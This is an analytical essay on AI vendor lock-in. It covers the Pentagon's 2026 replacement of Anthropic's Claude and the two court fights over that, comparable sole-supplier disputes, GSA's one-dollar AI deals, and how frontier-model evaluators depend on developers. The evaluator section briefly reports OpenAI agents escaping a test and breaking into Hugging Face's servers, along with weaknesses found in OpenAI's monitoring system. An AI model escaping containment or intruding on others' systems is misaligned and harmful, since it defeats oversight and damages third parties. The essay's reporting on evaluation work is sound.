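Agencies that depended little on Claude stopped using it almost immediately. The federal personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within a week. At the State Department, an internal message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The Pentagon, which relied on Claude most, gave itself the most time. Its March 5 memorandum set a limit of 180 days, which ended on September 1.

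*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a CBS News report that American forces kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the ban. *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that even starting to move those operations to other models would take more than a month.

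The department also kept negotiating. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The California court thought that the government might well have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public. This is consistent with the department still wanting Claude, but it doesn't show how much.

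Mythos, which Anthropic announced on April 7, was a more striking exception. Anthropic briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access to the model, and later gave access to government partners. According to press reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was setting up rules for other agencies to use it. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos.

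Some of this use needed no special exception, because the California court had suspended the president's ban on March 26, leaving civilian agencies such as NASA free to use Anthropic's models. The National Security Agency's reported use is better evidence that the government made an exception for something it couldn't get elsewhere, because the agency is part of the Defense Department, which was still treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a second designation. In May, Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" while insisting that the company remained a risk (Jain (2026), in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*).

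The government's treatment of the two products matches how replaceable each one was. Rivals were only slightly behind Claude, and the department began replacing it. Mythos had no equal in April, and parts of the government wanted it regardless of their view of Anthropic. Anthropic's offer to national security customers also helped, since it committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to them. The exception for Mythos doesn't seem to have helped Anthropic in the original dispute, since the department kept the designation and continued removing Claude.

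### The move to other models

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all of Anthropic's products by September 1. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described this deadline as earlier than the Pentagon's own, though the 180 days in the March memorandum also ended on that date.

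Michael told reporters that by September 10 the department had moved about 90 percent of the work on its classified systems off Claude and expected to finish that month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). It finished in October. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) noted that this was more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and that nobody had explained the delay.

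Accounts differ on when Claude was removed from Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and targeting. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still there in late September. Both could be true if most users had moved while part of the system still used Claude. Michael had led the negotiations and had an interest in making the move look easy. He also didn't say what the 90 percent was a percentage of, and the last tenth of a migration can contain the hardest work. The October date is therefore a better measure of how long the department depended on Claude than the September figure.

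Even so, the move was fast compared with the original approval. If a rival had started vetting in February 2026 and needed 18 months, as Anthropic did, the department would have waited until August 2027. Either the rivals had started earlier or the department hurried them through. Approval is an unusual part of the switching cost because the overseer largely controls how long it takes. A government that badly wants a second supplier can shorten the wait, at some risk to security, but a hospital that depends on somebody else's approval can't.

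It is unclear whether the military got worse models. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which didn't let staff build agents or connect AI to their email, so Claude might have been just as slow there. Both remarks are impressions, and a fair comparison would test the old and new models on the same military tasks.

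### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company challenged one designation there and the other in California, where it also challenged the president's order and Hegseth's post.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising the government, and the Fifth by giving the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The first law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems when an adversary might sabotage them. The court held that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid every defence contractor from doing any business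 with the company. By then the government had backed away from its claim about hidden access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and several agencies won on narrower grounds.

None of this obliged the Pentagon to keep Claude. The court said the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and its March order had expressly allowed a lawful move to other providers. The court objected to the punishment the government had imposed in addition to replacing Claude.

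The D.C. Circuit, which considered only the designation under the second law, refused in April to suspend it while the case went on. By then the department had ended its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on its work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

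Both rulings could stand because they concern different designations, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus. The California court blamed the publicity around the dispute. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company high clearances, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

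The disagreement matters to other vendors because if Anthropic's refusal caused the designation, a vendor that turns down the department's terms can expect the same. If its public criticism was the cause, a vendor might refuse quietly and lose only the contract. There is good evidence that the criticism was the cause, since the department complained in its own memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the refusal was clearly necessary as well, because the department had no apparent reason to blacklist a company that had accepted its terms.

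In court the government said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. The California judge took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared the company. A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if complying prevents the punishment, so the government would have weakened its ultimatum by taking this position in February. Hegseth had plainly implied then that complying would spare Anthropic, so the company probably didn't refuse because it expected to be punished either way. But the next vendor to receive such a threat may remember what the government said in court.

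The government also narrowed the penalty while defending it in court. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. But according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could use Claude for anything other than Pentagon work, and that the designation under the first law didn't even stop them from using it as a tool to write software for a military system.

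### Why the department went ahead

The best explanation for the department's decision to replace Claude is that several other developers were willing to accept its terms and had models that were not far behind. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, leaving Anthropic would have had serious drawbacks and no benefit for the department.

The department also expected to need AI for a long time. In the bargaining example, the incumbent that refuses is worth 70 a year, the substitute is worth 85, and the move costs 40. Over ten years, tolerating the refusal yields 700, while replacing the incumbent yields about 800, even if the handover takes eight months. A six-month handover would add less than 3. These numbers are invented, but they show why a customer with a long horizon can be right to leave even if it misses its deadline by weeks. Other suppliers can learn little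 from the missed deadline about whether the department will carry out its next threat.

None of this explains the label, because the department could simply have ended the contract and moved to other models, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. A plausible reason for going further is that the department wanted to deter other vendors from refusing its terms. Hegseth had just ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every AI contract, and the California court found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Officials announced the punishment on social media before completing the legally required paperwork. The D.C. Circuit's rejection of the retaliation claim doesn't rule out deterrence, since a customer can want to discourage refusals without wanting to punish speech.

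It is harder to show that deterrence worked. The main rivals had accepted Pentagon contracts before the blacklisting, so it can't have caused them to agree. Trade associations told the court that their members now feared similar treatment. In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, warning that its decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Such fear may make vendors more obedient, but it may also make them charge more or avoid building anything that only the Pentagon would buy.

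Anger probably also made the Pentagon more willing to carry out its threat. A source told Axios in February that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and had "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight".

### Why Anthropic held out

The small size of the contract explains part of Anthropic's refusal. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of the annual revenue that Axios reported in February. The threat of losing only this contract could hardly have made the company give up limits that it described as essential to its purpose.

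The label put far more revenue at risk than the loss of the contract did. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the contract and a seventh of the February revenue figure. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The projected losses are a litigant's own estimates, but there is no doubt that the measures would reduce Anthropic's revenue.

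So the size of the contract alone doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal. The company may have expected the courts to limit the damage, and the California court did suspend the measures within four weeks. It may also have been willing to lose billions over the two limits. Amodei said that the threats did not change the company's position, but a company would say that in either case. Despite its refusal, Anthropic kept bargaining, and emails from early March show that it was still looking for wording both sides could accept.

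Anthropic might also have overestimated how well being hard to replace protected it. Amodei cited Claude's "substantial value" to the armed forces when he asked the department to reconsider. But in the same statement he offered an orderly transition, which made it easier for the department to leave. A company relying on being hard to replace would have had reason to make leaving difficult.

### How far the case generalises

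A single case can disprove the idea that a sole supplier is safe from replacement, but it can't show how often customers back down, because cases where they do are much less likely to become public.

The Pentagon is also an unusual customer. It could pay for two systems during the handover and influence the speed of security approvals, and the biggest AI developers were competing for its business. The president could also order other agencies to stop using Claude. A hospital or a small government with one approved vendor has none of these advantages, and the same degree of dependence might make it give in.

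The overseer in this dispute wanted fewer safeguards. Anthropic's position on the classified networks helped it keep two limits in its military contracts for about two years, until rivals arrived that would accept "all lawful purposes". An overseer that wanted more safeguards could use the same kind of threat, but it might find fewer rivals willing to step in, or none. OpenAI and xAI gained a customer by accepting terms that placed little burden on them, whereas extensive testing or a slower release would burden every developer.

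## Sole suppliers in other government procurement

Outside AI, governments have also wanted to drop suppliers they depended on, and enough is public about some of those disputes to compare them with the removal of Claude. In each, the outcome depended on what the government threatened and what substitute it had, though other explanations are usually possible.

### SpaceX and the Dragon capsule

In June 2025 President Trump fell out with Elon Musk over a tax and spending bill and threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately". Dragon was the only American spacecraft that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station, as Senator Warren's office (2025) pointed out.

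NASA tried to avoid depending on one company by hiring both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry crews. But Boeing's Starliner suffered thruster failures and helium leaks on its first flight with astronauts in June 2024. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts came home on SpaceX's Dragon in March 2025. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on seats on Russia's Soyuz.

Musk withdrew his threat within hours. Carrying it out would have put at risk a NASA contract worth about $5 billion and much of SpaceX's other government business. The White House took its own threat further by ordering a review of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion in all. Reuters reported in *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say* that it wasn't yet clear whether the White House meant to cancel any of them.

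The review is a rare example of a government checking whether it could carry out a threat without too much harm to itself. On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies to fill in a "scorecard" for each SpaceX contract. The scorecards listed the contract's value and any viable competitors, according to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were essential to NASA and the Defense Department (Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025)). Futurism adds that they were judging the short term, so their conclusion doesn't show whether the government would keep SpaceX once competitors caught up.

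Dependence isn't the only possible explanation. Trump and Musk later reconciled, and cancelling contracts to punish a critic would have risked the kind of First Amendment case that Anthropic later won in California. Still, the scorecards included a question specifically about competitors, and officials reportedly kept the contracts because the agencies needed them.

The case is weaker evidence on whether threats change a supplier's behaviour, because Trump never set out terms that SpaceX could meet to keep its contracts. Musk said on June 11 that he regretted some of his posts, but by early July he was attacking the bill again and announcing a new political party.

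### Microsoft after the 2024 review

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

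The board could only make recommendations, and no agency publicly threatened to leave Microsoft. Google sold competing email and office software, but moving a large department to it would have meant converting files, retraining staff and replacing the security tools that came with Microsoft's licences. The Pentagon was instead considering buying more of Microsoft's products. Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt objected in May 2024 that this would deepen a dependence that had already proved dangerous.

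Microsoft nevertheless promised to put security ahead of new features, and tied part of its executives' pay to security. The government got this without threatening to replace Microsoft. The company had other reasons to act, since its private customers had read the same report and Congress was calling its president, Brad Smith, to testify. Officials may also have doubted that a rival would be safer. The case shows that publicity can still move a hard-to-replace supplier, at least when meeting the demand is also good for its business.

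### Fujitsu and Horizon

Fujitsu supplies Horizon, the accounting system used in Britain's post offices. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branch accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, the state-owned Post Office and other prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 of the people who ran those branches. In 2019 the High Court in London ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls.

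Public anger peaked in January 2024, after a television drama about the scandal. Many politicians wanted Fujitsu barred from public contracts, but the government did not bar it. Fujitsu offered to stop bidding for new government work until a public inquiry had finished, except when the work was for an existing customer or the government agreed that it needed Fujitsu.

The Post Office could not have left Fujitsu quickly. It had hired IBM to replace part of Horizon but abandoned that effort in 2016. It then tried to build its own replacement, which ran years late and far over budget. With about 11,500 branches still using Horizon every day, the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract, at about £40 million for the year to March 2026.

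Procurement law is another explanation for the government's restraint. Until February 2025, Britain had no central list of barred suppliers, and its rules made it hard to exclude a bidder for poor past work. The inquiry had also yet to report. This explains why Fujitsu could keep bidding for other contracts, but not why the Post Office extended the Horizon contract after trying to leave for a decade.

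The severity of the harm made little difference to the timetable. In the bargaining formula, a large enough h justifies any switching cost, but the formula assumes that a substitute exists. The Post Office had no substitute, and its branches could not operate without the accounting system.

### Boeing loses seven launches

In 2003 the US Air Force penalised Boeing, the leading supplier in a new rocket programme. It had given Boeing 19 of the first 28 launches and Lockheed Martin the other nine. It then emerged that Boeing employees had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition. The Air Force moved seven of Boeing's launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed and suspended three Boeing units from new government contracts for 20 months.

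Lockheed's Atlas V rocket was already flying and could carry many of the same satellites, so the Air Force could punish Boeing without grounding them. The evidence was also unusually clear, so doing nothing would have been awkward. Even so, the Air Force left Boeing with the rest of its launches. In 2006 the two companies merged their rocket businesses with the Pentagon's support. For most of the following decade, the military had a single launch supplier for its large satellites and couldn't have repeated the punishment.

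| Supplier | Threat | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 2025 | Cancel contracts | Only Russia's Soyuz for crews | Most contracts judged too important to cut |
| Microsoft, 2024 | None announced | Google, after a long migration | Agencies stayed and Microsoft promised reforms |
| Fujitsu, 2024 | Calls for a ban | None ready | Fujitsu paused most new bids and kept Horizon |
| Boeing, 2003 | Suspend and move launches | Lockheed Martin | Seven launches moved |

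The one government in the table that moved work away had a working substitute, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude. Four well-known cases can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that a substitute that doesn't work yet isn't enough, since NASA had a contract with Boeing and the Post Office had a replacement under construction. Microsoft and Fujitsu weren't replaced, but both made concessions that were small compared with losing the customer. An overseer without a substitute may therefore still win modest concessions.

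### Debarment and its exceptions

American agencies can debar a contractor, which excludes it from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. They can also suspend it during an investigation. Two exceptions matter for suppliers the government needs. Existing contracts normally continue, and an agency head can give an excluded company new work by stating a compelling reason in writing.

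The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after the company's guilty plea over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP was one of the military's biggest fuel suppliers, and it kept its existing contracts during the suspension, which the agency lifted after 16 months. The threat of exclusion therefore affects a supplier's future sales, and carrying it out harms the government less than an immediate break would. The threat is weakest against a company with a long contract that no other company can take over.

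A federal committee publishes yearly totals of suspensions and debarments, but the totals don't show how hard each company was to replace. Most exclusions fall on individuals and small firms. This may be because large contractors are too important to exclude, or because a large company can dismiss the people responsible, hire a compliance officer and sign an agreement with the agency, which a firm can't do if its owner committed the fraud. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare contractors of similar size and similar misconduct that had different numbers of competitors.

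### The Department of Agriculture's $112 million

Writers on lock-in often repeat that the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost. The figure comes from a study by Michael Garland, a specialist in government software purchasing, for NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google.

The claim has become more definite as it has been repeated. NetChoice (2023) wrote that an agency "was willing to spend" the extra money. The government-technology news site FedScoop, reporting on the study, wrote that the department spent it in 2021 to avoid switching costs it believed were even higher. By June 2026, *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny et al., 2026) had stated the payment as a fact and attributed the claim to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal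 contracts.

In December 2021, the GAO did rule on a Microsoft purchase by the department, but on a different point. It found that the department had unreasonably restricted the purchase to Microsoft's products, because it had no market research showing that other companies' products couldn't meet its standards or be adapted to meet them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Product Preference by USDA Needs Reconsideration* (2021). The GAO told the department to justify the restriction properly or open the purchase to competition. In rulings like this, the GAO decides whether the competition was fair and doesn't audit what a department overpaid.

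The $112 million is the difference between two suppliers' prices and leaves out the cost of moving. If the department weighed that saving against the cost of moving and stayed, it must have believed that moving would cost at least as much, counting any loss of quality. For a department of about 100,000 people, that is roughly $1,100 each, which is not absurd for retraining staff and converting years of files. But the GAO's finding suggests that the department hadn't looked closely at the alternatives. A supplier's leverage depends on what its customer believes about leaving, so a customer that never checks can give its supplier more leverage than the real switching cost would justify.

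Garland's estimates for the whole government deserve more caution because they apply an assumed price cut to total spending and don't subtract the cost of switching. His 2023 study estimated that competition could save up to $750 million a year, or 5 percent of $15 billion, the top of its range for annual spending on commercial software. In an update, NetChoice (2025), he raised the estimate to $3 billion, or 15 percent of $20 billion, citing his experience working with the government on software purchases since the first study.

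### A dollar per agency

In August 2025 GSA began offering AI models to federal agencies for almost nothing through OneGov, a programme that negotiates for the whole government at once. Any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 (GSA, 2025). A week later, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government on similar terms (GSA, 2025). Google charged $0.47 per agency, and xAI charged $0.42 for Grok.

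The immediate gain was large. In September 2026, GSA (2026) reported that its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees whose access they had expanded. If GSA measured the savings against list prices, the figure overstates what taxpayers saved, because agencies would probably not have bought that many licences at full price. Employees still got to use the tools, and agencies could try several models before committing money to any of them.

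Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the promotional prices carry the same risk as "buying-in", which federal purchasing rules warn officials about. In buying-in, a company bids below its costs and expects to recover the loss later through contract changes or overpriced follow-on work. In her view, agencies face the true costs at renewal, when staff have built their routines around a product. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, as quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

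Tillipman doesn't think the deals necessarily tie agencies to a product technically. The original OpenAI offer helps explain why. It consisted of the chat product and training, and GSA's list of what agencies would get did not mention an API, which would let an agency's own software call a model. Critics complained that without an API, agencies couldn't build the models into their systems, but its absence also limited how much code an agency would have to rewrite if it left. The offer could still create a habit of using the product. Tillipman said that most people stay with whatever they have because migrating is such a pain, and that she would weep if she lost the projects in her own Claude account.

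If an agency drops a popular model, some employees may keep using it out of habit on personal accounts, where the agency can't supervise them. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation hadn't approved.

Microsoft had already shown how a free offer can lead to a sale. After a White House meeting in 2021, it gave agencies free security upgrades for a limited period and helped install them. When the free period ended, an agency that didn't want to pay had to remove the upgrades and find a replacement. A ProPublica reporter who had spent two years covering Microsoft and other federal contractors heard the same promises in the push for AI that the Obama administration had made about cloud computing.

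### What happened when the dollar deals ended

The first renewals are a partial test of Tillipman's prediction. From October 2026, agencies paid for ChatGPT by use, with a 50 percent discount on tokens, no minimum order and no spending commitment. OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic followed with a 40 percent discount. Google extended its $0.47 price a second time, to the end of February 2027 (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Grok stayed at $0.42 until March 2027, according to GSA's price list, *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

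The increase is steep for heavy users. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $10 worth of tokens a month at list price. The agency paid $1 a year under the old deal and pays $600,000 a year with half off. No company could serve an agency for $1 a year indefinitely, so the increase alone doesn't prove that agencies lost leverage. Better evidence would be agencies paying more than comparable new customers, but discounts of 40 and 50 percent with no commitment suggest that they don't.

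However, the discounts protect agencies less than they seem to, partly because the vendor sets the list price they apply to. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) describes further terms on GSA's website, including "most-favored pricing protections", which ordinarily mean that the buyer gets the best price offered to similar customers. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings. These terms help, but the total bill still depends on how much staff use the models. Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that costs are hard to predict when customers pay by use. Paying by the token also suits software that calls a model automatically, so the new deals could create the technical dependence that the old ones mostly avoided.

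Competition seems to have restrained the vendors. An agency unhappy with OpenAI's new price could still get Gemini or Grok for less than a dollar. Renewals will be a harder test of whether competition restrains vendors once those offers end too.

The clearest sign of dependence came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025. In October 2026, with the dollar deal about to expire, the department announced that it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition. It said in its notice that only Claude could meet its needs, such as chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports Tillipman's view that the department appeared to admit dependence in the notice, and that inconvenience is not a normal reason to avoid competition.

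The department's argument was circular, because it defined the requirement as continuing the Claude service it already had. Several other models can write summaries. The department's own Food and Drug Administration had begun moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini earlier in the year, after the president's ban. Bad planning may explain the notice just as well as dependence on Claude. The department wanted to hold an open competition among AI vendors but hadn't finished it when the cheap deal ran out. A customer in that position has little leverage for a few months, even if switching would be easy with a year's notice.

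### Where concessions leave a record

The health department published its notice because federal rules generally require agencies to explain publicly why they are skipping competition. The Agriculture Department's case became public because a competitor could challenge the purchase. Officials who quietly drop a demand don't have to file a similar explanation, so collections of public disputes overrepresent open fights.

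Comparing cases can still rule out some claims, such as that terrible harm guarantees a quick replacement. Agencies' written justifications are a more promising source than newspaper stories for estimating how often concessions occur. A researcher could collect the notices that justify buying without competition and the statements of compelling reasons for using excluded firms, then check how many competitors each supplier really had. Contract drafts would be better still, because they would show a concession wherever a safeguard in the first draft is missing from the last.

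## Evaluators: when only one tester is trusted

Burnat and Davidson's model of lock-in gives audits a large role and assumes the auditor is independent. Real evaluators can be careless, or soften a verdict to keep a developer's goodwill. The available remedies depend partly on how many other evaluators people trust.

### Who gains when evaluators are scarce

Suppose a law lets developers release a frontier model only after a recognised evaluator has approved it, and the government recognises only one. If that evaluator does careless work, the government can threaten to withdraw recognition. But if it followed through, nobody could approve new models, and the government would have to block every release or let models out untested until another evaluator was ready. An evaluator that knows this has little reason to fear the threat. If the government recognised five evaluators, it could drop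 a careless one and send the work to the other four.

The evaluator can in turn threaten a developer with a bad verdict or no verdict. Suppose a release is worth 100 to the developer with the trusted evaluator's approval and 90 with no approval at all. If the evaluator demands an extra safeguard, the developer will add it as long as it costs less than 10. If approval from a more lenient evaluator would make the release worth 96, the developer will spend at most 4 to satisfy the trusted one. If the law forbids release without the trusted evaluator's approval, the developer will spend up to 100. An evaluator whose approval is legally required could insist on a valuable safeguard, but it could also work slowly, overcharge or insist on a pet theory.

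The developer can also threaten to use another evaluator or refuse access. Switching is pointless if regulators and buyers ignore every other tester, so an honest evaluator can publish bad news without being replaced by a more lenient one. Scarcity protects the evaluator less against a developer that refuses all testing. Where testing is voluntary, the developer in the example loses only 10 by refusing, however few evaluators there are.

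### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Its donors include Britain's AI Security Institute, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical advice. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over six months.

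Donations don't give an evaluator access to models, though. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download.

Taxpayers fund the British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the results as a partial assessment of what the model could do in certain areas at one point in time. A government tester has secure funding but is open to political pressure, as the Trump administration's request about the British institute showed.

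Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo complained that outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release, even though the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. This had just happened at OpenAI, whose agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In September the chief executives of several developers agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

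Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the team's equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms of the assessments.

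| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

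Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

Some of the other arrangements look more like ordinary business. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm it has partnered with since 2025 to bring Claude to the firm's clients. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work. A developer that can't replace a scarce evaluator may still be able to buy it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

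New evaluators face high barriers to entry. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, has explained that it competes with frontier developers for staff because it has to hire people who could work at one. Developers must also trust an evaluator with their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models.

### What control over access buys

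METR has been unusually frank about its dependence on developers. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information. It also says that METR's need for good relations with companies affected its judgement. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

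Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a careful evaluator would presumably have applied the same standard to weak claims that favored a company. Because companies could leave silently, outsiders also wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

On the other hand, METR has criticised developers and kept its access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discussed the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and METR (2026) said in May that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Testers from METR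 and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI later made a preliminary agreement to have METR test it again.

The terms have improved as well. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review, though it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had negotiated those terms before the new access began. In the November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material.

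METR's reputation probably explains some of this. Anthropic would have looked bad if it had replaced METR with an unknown firm after the May review. However, the developers that invited METR were willing to be criticised, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a developer with something serious to hide would act.

OpenAI's programme also gives evaluators less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. He spoke of "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the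 relationships. OpenAI chose respected evaluators, but their reputation hasn't been enough to make it keep the whole promise.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees who know where the problems are. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI had earlier brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had published its findings in late August. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

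OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly.

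Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needs. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was fair. Only Korbak's case has a reported link to METR.

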